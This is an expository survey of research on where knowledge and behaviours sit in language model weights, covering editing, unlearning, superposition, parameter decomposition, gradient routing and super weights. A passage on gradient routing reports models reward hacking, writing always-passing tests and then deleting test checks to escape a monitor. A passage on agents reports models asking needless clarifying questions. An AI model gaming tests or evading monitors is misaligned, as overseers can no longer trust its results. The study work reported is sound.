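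The trained edit at the 16 heads chosen by probing worked about as well as applying the same objective across all the heads. But edits at random heads often worked just as well, even though those same heads had done so badly before. Wang and Veitch then trained edits at 24 single heads picked at random. Five of the edits matched the full alignment, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy. The probe-selected heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which test the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers rather than what it writes. These results cover one behaviour in one model, but a single counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit, even a very small one, doesn't necessarily reveal where a behaviour is stored.

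Comparisons with random controls have cast just as much doubt on the use of localization in unlearning. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained two models to forget 10% of a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. They let the training change only a tenth of the columns of the last MLP matrices. They chose these columns either at random or with one of three published methods that select columns by their apparent relevance to the facts.

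How much a model forgets depends on when training stops, and more forgetting usually means more collateral damage. Lee and colleagues therefore followed each run over its whole course. They measured how readily the model could still reproduce the answers it should forget and the answers it should keep, then computed the area under the resulting curve. A higher score means a better trade-off:

| Columns chosen by | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
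|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

Random choice performed best on both models, although its lead over WAGLE on Llama is within the variation between runs. Lee and colleagues had to adapt MemFlex and WAGLE to score whole columns, which neither was designed to do, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to the two methods.

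### Whether a fact has one place

A localisation method can do worse than random choice because it found the wrong place, or because there is no single right place. To tell which, Lee and colleagues built a model in which they knew where the facts were stored. They first trained it on only the 90% of facts it should keep, then trained only a random tenth of its columns on the remaining facts, so that everything it learned about these facts went into known weights.

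Two versions of unlearning then started from this model. One could change only the columns that had learned the facts, as if a perfect localisation method had found them, and the other only a different random tenth of the columns. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, none of the 16 comparisons showed a significant difference (every p-value was above 0.3). With negative preference optimisation, which treats the answers to be forgotten as bad examples, Llama scored 0.619 when unlearning was limited to the columns that had learned the facts and 0.625 when it was limited to the others. Each comparison used only five runs, so small advantages could have gone unnoticed, but the average scores differed very little.

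One possible reason is that unlearning usually trains on the model's final output, and many different weight changes can produce the same output. Lee and colleagues therefore trained the model to match the output of every MLP block in the model that had never seen the facts. Changing the wrong columns reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the right ones, so knowing exactly which weights had learned the facts gave almost no advantage in making the model forget them.

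The set-up leaves out attention and is artificial, since ordinary training updates all the weights at once. But fixing the location in advance avoids a circularity that *LACUNA* (2026) points out. If researchers use one attribution method to decide where a fact is, and then score other methods against that answer, they learn only whether the methods agree. *LACUNA*'s testbed also fixes the location before the model sees the data, down to individual weights. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats the choice of which weights to update as a separate question from where the knowledge is.

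In ordinary models, even the apparent location of a fact can change with the wording of the question. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested the idea behind knowledge neurons, that a small fixed set of hidden units holds each fact. They asked for the same facts in several phrasings, used three attribution methods to find the neurons for each phrasing, and calculated

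consistency = neurons found for more than one phrasing / neurons found for any phrasing

A fact with a fixed set of neurons would score close to 1. In Llama 3 8B, all three methods put 77% of the facts below the cut-off for consistency, and these facts averaged 0.03. The 77% figure depends on the cut-off, but even the facts above it averaged only 0.16 to 0.19. The share of inconsistent facts was 42% in GPT-2 and 55% in Llama 2 7B.

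Low consistency might just mean that the attribution methods are noisy. Chen and colleagues checked this by trying to erase each fact, setting the weights of the neurons found for one phrasing to zero. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B, the erasure scored 0.34 on that phrasing and 0.04 on the others. For the more consistent facts, it scored 0.28 and 0.30 respectively. So the neurons had some effect on the phrasing used to find them, but for most facts this effect hardly carried over to other phrasings.

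Erasing the neurons for all the phrasings together raised the score on other wordings from 0.04 to 0.40. But the score for leaving unrelated questions alone fell from 0.90 to 0.50, and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose by 105%. Some of this damage may come simply from zeroing more neurons. Chen and colleagues propose that neurons correspond to particular queries rather than to facts, and that attention selects which neurons to use. Benz and colleagues' small test on the Eiffel Tower, where three phrasings led to three different layers, is consistent with this proposal.

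### Locating the lookup instead of the output

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) make the best case for localisation, while accepting most of the criticism of causal tracing. They also found that editing the locations it identified was often no better than training the whole model. They argue that this is because causal tracing and similar methods select the parts of the model with the largest effect on the output, which tend to be the parts that turn a fact into an answer. The fact itself may enter the residual stream earlier, when MLP blocks retrieve what the model has learned about the subject.

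This difference should matter most when someone asks the question in a new format. If an edit only changes how the model completes "LeBron James plays the sport of", the model may still use the original "basketball" in the stream to answer a multiple-choice question. If the edit changes the lookup, "basketball" never enters the stream, so every later use of the fact should change.

Guo and colleagues found the lookup blocks in two ways. For 1,567 athletes in three sports, they trained probes on each layer's activations to predict the athlete's sport and chose the layers where accuracy rose steeply. The facts in Meng and colleagues' dataset don't fall into a few categories, so probes were impractical. For these facts, Guo and colleagues first found the parts of the model that directly affected the final scores, then the MLP blocks that most affected the answer through those parts.

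They then fine-tuned only the chosen blocks of Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B on new, false answers. The controls, which are needed to support a claim about location, included fine-tuning blocks chosen by causal tracing, random parts of the network, random MLP blocks, all MLP blocks, and the whole model. The tracing, lookup and random choices had the same number of trainable weights.

When Guo and colleagues changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, only the lookup edits carried over well to multiple-choice questions, outperforming every other kind of edit by more than 40%. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the true sports of the other half. Models edited at the locations identified by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of those sports, while models with lookup edits recovered about 20%. This may be because edits guided by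 tracing left the original sport in the early layers, where probes could still identify it almost perfectly. Probes identified it least often after lookup edits.

The advantage did not hold in every task. When the task was changing every player of one sport to golf, edits at most locations did about equally well, and lookup edits were slightly better only on multiple-choice questions. The retraining test was informative for only one of the tasks. On Meng and colleagues' facts, none of the edited models relearned the old answers, so the test couldn't distinguish between the methods. Lookup edits still transferred best to multiple-choice questions about those facts.

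Guo and colleagues' results need not contradict those of Hase and colleagues or Lee and colleagues. Hase and colleagues mainly measured success on the original prompt, where edits at almost any layer do well. Lee and colleagues placed their facts in random columns throughout the network, so those locations did not correspond to a lookup stage. Location may matter little for changing an answer but more for making the change hold across formats. The lookup blocks are whole layers that serve many facts, and finding them took manual analysis, so the result isn't evidence that each fact has its own location.

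### Located layers and components in 2026

Findings about facts may be a poor guide to habits, which depend on the whole context. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (October 2026), Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe studied models that ask needless questions. The agent in their test sees a short request, such as to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and a list of three items. It must either act on one item or ask a clarifying question. Four of the five models asked a question on more than 80% of the requests that had only one possible meaning.

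Zavattari and colleagues located the decision with probes and then tested that location causally. They changed the activation along only one direction, at one layer of each model, and this turned between 72% and 100% of the needless questions into actions. Random directions changed at most one case in 74, but they were tested only with a milder version of the procedure, which also weakens the effect of the located direction. With that milder version on Qwen2.5-3B, the located direction changed 15 cases out of 74 and the random one changed none. The location was therefore well supported by the standards of causal tests.

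Zavattari and colleagues then tested whether locating the decision helped with training. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that learns a low-rank change to the weights, in two versions with the same corrections and settings. One version could change only a band of layers around the located decision, and the other could change all layers. A model passed if it needed at least 50% less correction by a simulated overseer, lost no more than 10 of about 100 legitimate questions, and kept its general abilities.

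| Model | Located band only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Passed 3 of 3 runs | Failed all 3 (lost 11 to 14 legitimate questions) |
| Gemma 2 2B | Failed its only run (never asked) | Passed its only run |
| OLMo 3 7B | Failed all 3 (lost 12 to 15 legitimate questions) | Passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Failed all 3 (lost 51 to 92 legitimate questions) | Passed 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | Passed 1 of 3 | Passed 3 of 3 |

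Training only the located band consistently beat training all layers on just one model, Qwen, and training all layers was usually the safer choice. Even the Qwen result is hard to attribute to the band's location, because the band had 3.3 million trainable weights against 15 million for all layers, and the comparison did not include an equally narrow band elsewhere in the network. Training fewer weights might have been enough to preserve the model's answers to legitimate questions.

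An edit can also fail because the band of layers it changes is too narrow. On Gemma, a band of three layers was too small for the model to learn the corrections. With bands of 8 to 12 layers, the model learned to stop asking altogether. It learned to act on clear requests and still ask about ambiguous ones only when the band covered 18 of the 26 layers. Never asking seems to need less capacity than asking only when a request is ambiguous.

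Zavattari and colleagues tried to predict in advance which models would suit a local edit. Their first rule used the angle between the decision direction and a direction for the style of the reply. The two were nearly at right angles in Qwen and overlapped in Gemma. For OLMo, whose angle resembled Qwen's, the rule predicted that editing the located band would pass and training all layers would fail, but the opposite happened. Both this rule and a second one, based on how deep in the network the decision lay, failed on Phi-4. They had agreed to stop there, and did not fit a third rule to the same five models. The tests used a small artificial task, and only five of the thirteen model families they considered showed the mixture of behaviour that the tests needed.

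Unlearning has to meet a harder standard, because it should remove the target knowledge and leave related knowledge intact. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, November 2026) tested four ways of locating knowledge before deleting it. None clearly outperformed untargeted edits, though some of the tests were inconclusive.

Their clearest failure came from parameter decomposition, a method that splits a network's weights into simpler components. In a model with 67 million weights, they used six settings to search for components whose removal would delete one of 34 facts. Weak edits left the facts in place, and stronger ones damaged neighbouring facts or the model's performance on general text. The search sometimes led to the same components for different facts. Because the method failed on the facts used to fit it, they did not test it on new ones.

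A related method did somewhat better on facts about film directors in Qwen3-1.7B. Deleting the located components was more selective than deleting random ones, clearly in one decomposition and slightly in the other, so the location carried some information. But accuracy fell only from 0.90 to between 0.66 and 0.70 before neighbouring facts suffered. Proud and Fram compared this with RMU, an untargeted method that trains a model so that its activations on the target text move towards a random direction. RMU lowered accuracy by about 0.70, but they did not check how much damage it did at that point. RMU therefore removed more, but it is unclear which method was more selective.

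In another test, Proud and Fram took a retrained version of the 67-million-weight model and reset the vectors it assigns to 140 input tokens, covering 27 facts. Recall fell to 0.06. Copying in the corresponding vectors from another model, after fitting a linear map between the two, brought recall back to between 0.77 and 0.82. The same kind of transplant also raised recall from 0.03 to 0.60 in a reference model trained on text filtered to leave those subjects out. The copied vectors evidently contained many of the facts, so the recovery doesn't show that most of the knowledge had survived in deeper layers. The method also works only for names that are a single token, and only one of the 307 names they checked in Qwen3 was.

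In the remaining test, a random-edit control weakened the apparent evidence for localisation. PISCES, a method that removes selected features from the weights, deleted knowledge of Harry Potter and the Republic of Ireland from Gemma 2 2B. When Proud and Fram tried to restore the knowledge by further training, most of the matched RMU models recovered, while the PISCES models stayed below the threshold for recovery. However, when they applied the same operation to randomly chosen features, several of those models also resisted recovery, even though the initial edit had removed less. The resistance may therefore come from how PISCES edits weights and have little to do with the features it selects. Proud and Fram could not separate the two explanations because the random controls were incomplete and did not fully match the damage done by the targeted edits.

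## Why one weight serves many features

When Proud and Fram tried to delete single facts from a small model, edits strong enough to remove a fact also damaged neighbouring facts, probably because superposition makes the facts share weights. The residual stream of GPT-2 XL can hold at most 1,600 directions at right angles to one another. If the model represents more features than that, some must overlap, so a change along one feature's direction also affects others.

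### Three features in two dimensions

A small example has three features in two dimensions, with directions of length 1 that lie 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. Suppose the network adds a feature's direction to the stream when the feature is present, and later reads the feature by taking the dot product of the stream with that direction. If only feature 2 is present, its readout is correctly 1. The overlap makes the readouts for features 1 and 3 −0.5 instead of 0, but a ReLU sets both to 0.

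Now suppose someone deletes feature 1 by projecting out its direction, replacing every vector x in the stream with x − (x·w₁)w₁. In this example, that sets the first coordinate to zero. Feature 2's vector becomes (0, 0.87), and its readout falls from 1 to 0.75, even though feature 1 wasn't present. Feature 3 loses a quarter of its readout in the same way. Replacing a weight matrix W that writes to the stream with W − w₁w₁ᵀW permanently applies the same projection to everything W writes.

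Deleting a direction reduces another feature's readout by a fraction equal to the square of the dot product between that feature's direction and the deleted one. A dot product of 0.1 reduces the readout by only 1%, so in a wide model a deletion may slightly weaken a great many features with little visible harm to any one of them.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed when a network benefits from crowding its features like this. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of features, x, into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

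x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the features' directions, and b is a constant that can cancel small amounts of interference. When features were present most of the time, the networks represented only the most important ones, in directions at right angles to each other. As features became rarer, the networks represented more of them. With five equally important features in two dimensions, each present 5% of the time, the directions formed a regular pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never used superposition.

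The triangle shows why rarity matters. Let each of the three features be either 0 or 1, and let each equal 1 with probability p, independently of the others. Leaving out b, a network that gives two features a dimension each and drops the third has an average squared error of p. The triangle makes no error when at most one feature is present. When two are present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, for a total squared error of 0.5. When all three are present, their directions cancel and the error is 3. On average this comes to

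1.5p² + 1.5p³

If each feature is present 1% of the time, the triangle's error is about 0.00015, compared with 0.01 for dropping a feature. Crowding the features together no longer reduces the error when each is present half the time, because the triangle's error is then 0.56, compared with 0.5 for dropping a feature.

Most things a language model knows about, such as the Space Needle, appear in very few sentences, so having features share weights should usually be worthwhile. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how far their results apply to real networks, and suspected that the neat geometry is partly specific to the toy model.

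### Interference between weights

If the features on both sides of a weight matrix are in superposition, the connections between them overlap as well. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call this weight superposition in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. It is easiest to see in virtual weights, which give the direct effect of one feature on another and are calculated by multiplying the matrices between them. In the triangle, the virtual weight from a feature to a readout is the dot product of their directions. Three of the nine virtual weights equal 1, and the other six equal −0.5. A network that only has to copy its features does not need the six negative weights. They are interference weights, which exist because the directions overlap.

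The triangle also shows why editing one number rarely changes only one connection. Suppose the network writes feature 1 as (1.2, 0) instead of (1, 0), while all three readouts stay the same. Feature 1's effects on all three readouts change, to 1.2, −0.6 and −0.6.

Olah and colleagues suggest telling useful virtual weights from interference by their effect on the loss, the measure of prediction error that training minimises. A weight is useful if removing it increases the loss. In a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the useful weights were similar across two training runs with different random starts, but the interference weights were not. In a more complicated toy model, the two kinds overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not have separated them. The researchers describe these results as preliminary and ask readers to hold them with low confidence.

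Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the same thing in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights, trained on real text. Each MLP neuron responded to several unrelated things, so they trained a transcoder, a wider network that imitates the MLP block using 4,096 easier-to-interpret features. They then calculated the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

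One of the weights they examined is involved when the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight running directly from "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. Other parts of the model lower the score of "utions" enough that the weight has almost no effect on the final prediction.

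Turner and colleagues measured each weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse, which they estimated over about 537 million tokens:

effectiveness = ½ × average over text of Varₚ(a)

Here a is the list of the weight's effects on the scores of all possible next tokens, and Varₚ is the variance of those effects when each token counts in proportion to its probability p. If the weight changes only one token's score, by an amount a, the variance is p(1 − p)a², where p is that token's probability. In a made-up example, raising the score of a token with probability 0.0001 by 5 gives an effectiveness of about 0.00125. Raising the score of a token with probability 0.5 by 1 gives 0.125, a hundred times as much. A large weight can have very little effect if it raises the score of a token that is almost never plausible when the weight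 is active.

A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss from removing it. Measuring this takes a great deal of data because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. Turner and colleagues therefore used random samples of weights to study the model as a whole. They measured one sample of 1,111 weights over a billion tokens.

Weights of every size included both helpful and harmful ones. The largest weights of one feature for Chinese text were sensible, helpful connections. Another feature responded mainly to the ends of French words, but its largest weights were on Arabic-script tokens, and these were ineffective or harmful. Effectiveness was a better guide than size to whether a weight helped. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but at moderate effectiveness helpful and harmful weights were mixed.

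Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from about 3.3. However, roughly half of the virtual weights in a larger sample were helpful on average. Even counting only the statistically clear cases, the model has tens of millions of useful virtual weights but only 2.9 million actual ones, so each actual weight must contribute to many useful virtual weights. Nobody can simply delete the harmful virtual weights, because each is a product of the model's matrices and no edit to the actual weights would remove it alone.

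### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition looks for better units than single weights. It splits each matrix into a sum of simple components, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any given input. Proud and Fram's deletion tests used components of this kind. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each matrix as

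W = Σ U꜀V꜀ᵀ + Δ

Each component U꜀V꜀ᵀ has rank one, like a ROME edit. It responds to activations along V꜀ and writes along U꜀. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder, Δ, makes the sum exact, and training keeps Δ small.

Many sums of this form equal W, and most of them say nothing about how the model works. To find an informative one, the method trains a second network to predict, for each token, how important each component is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then runs the model with the weights

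W′ = Σ m꜀U꜀V꜀ᵀ + m_ΔΔ

where each multiplier m꜀ can lie anywhere between the component's predicted importance and 1. A component with importance 1 must stay, and one with importance 0 can be kept, weakened or removed. The training objective penalises any difference between the outputs of the two versions of the model. It also penalises high importance values, and components that are important on too many inputs.

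The outputs must match for every permitted combination of multipliers, which is a stricter test than removing all the unimportant components at once. Two components might cancel out, for example, so that removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one changes it. The stricter test also rules out decompositions that match the outputs by using a special component for each input to produce the right answer.

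Researchers have gradually made the method stricter and reduced the compute it needs. Attribution-based decomposition, introduced in 2025, used components as large as the whole network and worked only on toy models. Later that year, stochastic decomposition switched to rank-one components and tested random combinations of multipliers. The 2026 version, from the company Goodfire and its collaborators, adds an adversary that searches for the combination that changes the output most.

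Bushnaq and colleagues used this version to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. This produced 9,972 active components, of which the model needed about 205 at each token. Keeping only the components judged important raised the loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, roughly the level the original model reached a tenth of the way through training. So the components reproduce much of the model's behaviour but also miss a good deal of it.

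How faithful they are depends on how hard the adversary searches. The usual measure is the KL divergence between the two models' outputs, which is zero when their probabilities match and grows as they differ. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, setting all the decomposed matrices to zero gives about 67. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant components therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than they achieved, but they don't think perfect robustness is the right goal, because an adversary can exploit interference in parts of the network that an input doesn't otherwise use.

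One of their examples shows how easily a small set of components can be mistaken for a full explanation. After "The princess lost", the full model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. Six components gave "her" a probability of 0.895 when everything else was switched off. But when an adversary chose which of the other components to leave partly on, the probability dropped below 0.0005. A search that took the adversary into account kept 150 components, which still gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under attack. The six evidently raise the probability of the right word, while many others lower the probability of competing words.

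Bushnaq and colleagues also used the decomposition to edit the model. They picked a component in the third layer's last MLP matrix that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and replaced its write direction so that the model would predict "o", turning every emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked, but fine-tuning with LoRA on 947 examples produced "o" with less effect on other text, both nearby and in general. With only 10 examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed text elsewhere more. They chose this task because the model seemed to have a few components devoted to emoticons, so other behaviours may be harder to edit this way.

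*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduces the computation needed by decomposing only what the model uses on chosen text. The method trains on both the chosen text and general text. On the chosen text, the components must reproduce the output without Δ. On general text, Δ stays fully on so that it can account for everything else the model does. Without general text, the components could take arbitrary values in directions the chosen text never uses, and deleting them would have unpredictable effects on other inputs.

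On the same four-layer model, they decomposed the processing of CSS, a language for styling web pages, into 1,638 components, using about 7% of the computing needed for the full decomposition. A model made of these components alone behaved much like the original on CSS (KL divergence about 0.6) but failed on every other language they tried (KL divergence 2 or more). But they couldn't remove CSS from the original model by deleting all 1,638, because many are also active on other text. Deleting single components specific to CSS harmed the model's CSS predictions and left its predictions for other languages unchanged.

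Vigouroux and Sharkey made their cleanest edits to a 12-layer model with 85 million weights, not counting those that represent tokens. The model had learned that programmers usually follow "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". They found 248 components involved in the two completions. Deleting the components specific to one completion suppressed it and left the model's output on other text almost unchanged (KL divergence below 0.01). They then swapped the write directions of two components, one specific to each completion, and rescaled them. The model now completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". The swap worked for both pairs of components they tried, even though training had not optimised the components for it. It is therefore better evidence than the deletions that they had found the real connections.

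These are short memorised sequences, though, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect facts about the world to be harder. The method can also miss one of two mechanisms that do the same job, because the penalty on importance favours keeping only one and the other ends up in Δ. Vigouroux and Sharkey found preliminary signs of this in the CSS decomposition but not in the one for numpy and pandas.

It is also doubtful that the components are fixed units of the model. In the four-layer model, the targeted method found 77 components for the numpy and pandas prompts, while the full decomposition used 1,708 on the same inputs, partly because components that are always active together on the chosen text can merge into one. When full decompositions were run from different random starts, the directions of their best-matched components had average cosine similarities of only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical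 directions. Good edits may need only components that suit the task, but a single decomposition is not enough evidence that a behaviour is stored in a particular component.

### Making storage separable during training

Another option is to train the model so that different behaviours use different weights. One way is to force most weights to be zero, which leaves fewer connections for behaviours to share. Turner and colleagues summarise two studies of these weight-sparse transformers. Gao and colleagues isolated small circuits for individual tasks, but found that sparser models were less capable for their size, a trade-off that improved as the models grew. Drori repeated the approach and found that the circuits were small and easy to interpret but could misrepresent how the model does the task.

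Gradient routing leaves the network dense and controls which weights learn from which examples. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Data Filtering*) wanted a language model whose knowledge of biology they could remove after training. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each layer. Articles labelled as biology updated only these weights. They switched off the reserved weights on a tenth of the other articles, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

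The finished model, trained with gradient routing, was worse at predicting biology text than models that were trained without the biology articles and were equally good on other topics. Articles on other subjects also contain some biology, and a model trained on filtered data learns it throughout its weights. With gradient routing, the reserved weights seem to take up much of this stray material even when nobody has labelled it.

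Shilov and colleagues tested this more directly on a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. When they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, the final model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

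The Wikipedia model was also slow to relearn biology. With further training on the subject, it took 350 steps to match a model with nothing removed, as did a model trained without biology and related subjects. A model treated with RMU, the untargeted unlearning method, took 50. The Wikipedia model needed about 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same performance on general text. These models are tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well they predicted text, which may not show whether a dangerous ability is gone.

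Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to much larger, already trained models in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote a solution to each arithmetic puzzle and a test for that solution, and earned full reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by writing a test that always passes, which a monitor would flag, or in other ways the monitor would miss. When Ward and colleagues penalised flagged answers, the model stopped writing tests that always pass but learned to cheat by deleting one of the test's checks, which it did about 26% of the time.

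For gradient routing, the researchers froze the original weights and added two sets of new neurons to every MLP block. Flagged answers updated only the second set, and other answers updated both. They also trained the first set alone on separate programming problems where cheating was impossible. By the end of training, the model cheated on up to 38% of puzzles with both sets in place. Removing the second set brought cheating of all kinds close to zero. On a version of the puzzles where it could not cheat, the model still solved about 16 percentage points more than before training. When both sets instead learned from every answer, removing one left the model cheating about 22% of the time, which suggests that routing contributed to the drop in cheating.

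The Spanish seemed to be stored in the second set, but it is less clear that the cheating was. A model that already earns full reward from the flagged trick gains little by finding others, so the unflagged kinds may never have developed. Shilov and colleagues had reported that unlabelled examples mainly update the reserved weights, but Ward and colleagues saw little sign of this in their smaller models.

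They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded programming sessions. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When prompted to cheat, the routed model never did, while a model trained only on honest sessions cheated about 30% of the time. Without that prompt, most methods produced little cheating, and the differences between them were unclear. The experiment used one training run per method and 99 test tasks.

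Routing often somewhat reduced performance on the intended task. Unflagged answers train both sets of neurons, so useful skills can end up in the second set, which the researchers later remove. In two of six toy environments with a much smaller model, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero when the researchers omitted the training that used the first set alone. Routing can also fail to remove the cheating if what the second set learns from flagged examples doesn't carry over to unflagged ones. Because the original weights stay frozen, routing separates only what the new training adds, and what the model had already learned stays mixed together.

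## Where structural signals and behavioural traits are stored

Some behaviours are spread more widely across a network's weights than others. Recalling a fact seems to involve MLP blocks in several layers. Some internal signals depend on far fewer weights, in the extreme case just one. Other behaviours, including some habits, depend on small contributions from a great many neurons.

### Super weights

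Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Zeroing 7,000 other very large weights instead, some of them larger than this one, lowered accuracy by less than one point. Llama-7B doesn't degrade gracefully when this one weight is removed, as Hinton and colleagues' small network did when they removed units from it.

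Yu and colleagues call such numbers super weights. Most of the models they examined have no more than three, and none has more than six. All of them are in the last matrix of an MLP block, the kind of matrix that ROME edits. Most are in the first few layers, though one of OLMo-7B's four is in layer 24 of 32. Super weights in the same model often share a row of the matrix, so they write to the same coordinate of the residual stream. Their positions stay the same after further training to follow instructions.

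One pass through the model is enough to find a super weight. Each coordinate of an MLP block's output is a sum of products, one for each hidden unit, and in layer 2 of Llama-7B a single product outweighs all the others:

(Wh)₃₉₆₈ ≈ W₃₉₆₈,₇₀₀₃ × h₇₀₀₃

The super weight is in the row that produces the abnormally large output and the column that multiplies the abnormally large hidden activation. The output is a massive activation, a value far larger than the rest of the stream. Massive activations appear in a few fixed coordinates, mostly at the first token. The large value persists from layer to layer because the stream is a running sum and later blocks add little to that coordinate. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight, the massive activation shrank by 75%.

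In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the same process in other models. In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations are created by the MLP block in the second layer, the same layer where Yu and colleagues found that model's super weight. Near the end of the network, another MLP block cancels these activations by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign.

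The values grow so large because MLP blocks in recent models multiply two numbers to get each hidden activation. Both are weighted sums of the block's inputs, and the first also passes through SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Suppose one input coordinate has a large positive value x, and its weights into hidden unit j are gⱼ and uⱼ. Then

hⱼ ≈ gⱼuⱼx² if gⱼ is positive, and close to 0 if it is negative

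so doubling x roughly quadruples the output. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, derived this result and found that in each of six models a single input coordinate controls whether a massive activation appears. In Llama 3.2 1B it is coordinate 894. In one example, its value was 8.8 at the first token, while every other coordinate there was below 2. One of the 8,192 hidden units accounts for nearly all of the response to this coordinate, so the block adds little more than a multiple of one column of W.

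To test the coordinate's role, Mao and colleagues gave the block random numbers as input. Moving the largest number to coordinate 894 produced a massive activation, but moving it to other coordinates did not. One step of Sun and colleagues' calculation assumes that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged at these tokens, but Mao and colleagues found this to be roughly true in only one of their six models.

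### From massive activations to attention

A massive activation affects later layers through normalisation. Before each attention or MLP block, these models rescale the stream's vector to a fixed length. For example, rescaling the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −3) to length √2 gives (1, 1) and (0.45, −1.34), which are easy to tell apart. If the first coordinate is 100 instead of 1, the results are (1.41, 0.01) and (1.41, −0.04), which are nearly identical. Later blocks therefore receive almost the same vector for the first token, whatever the text is. Sun and colleagues compare this vector to an extra set of parameters.

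Attention heads can use a constant vector of this kind. The proportions of attention that a head gives to tokens must add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. According to the usual explanation, summarised in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026), the model sends the surplus attention to a token with little meaning, called an attention sink. The sink is usually the first token. Sun and colleagues add that sinks bias some heads towards nearby words.

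Researchers disagree about how closely massive activations and attention sinks are linked. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) treats the sinks as a consequence of massive activations, and reports that its remedy made the sinks much weaker without removing them. But Sun and colleagues could suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text, for instance by changing the normalisation. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites an experiment in which a change to the attention calculation during training suppressed massive activations while the sinks persisted. So although many current models rely on the chain from super weight to massive activation to attention sink, a model with a different design may work without it.

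The chain explains only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues removed Llama-7B's super weight but restored the massive activation at the layer where it first appears, the model recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. The super weight must matter in other ways, perhaps through its smaller effects on other tokens. Removing it also made common words and punctuation more likely. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

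### Replacing a super weight

Size alone is a poor guide to which weights matter this much. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, removed the super weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, and perplexity rose enormously in all five. They then removed the two largest weights from the last MLP matrices of five other models, with no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights aren't universal, but the second test doesn't show this, because they chose the weights by size instead of looking for abnormal activations. The second group included Llama 3.2 1B, where Mao and colleagues found a massive activation that comes almost entirely from one column.

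*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin et al., 2026) reports a similar weakness at the level of neurons. Disabling 3 to 10 particular neurons was enough to destroy a model's language ability, and almost all of these neurons were in the last MLP matrices of the outer layers.

An important weight can also be a bad place to make changes. Subramanian and colleagues trained OLMo-1B on science questions while changing only its supposed super weights, between 100 and 8,192 of them. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to about 25%, which is chance level. Training 4,096 random positions in the same kind of matrix instead raised accuracy to 64.2%, although they ran this comparison only once. Yu and colleagues list just two super weights for OLMo-1B, so nearly all the supposed super weights were just very large weights, and the result is stronger evidence about large weights than about super weights.

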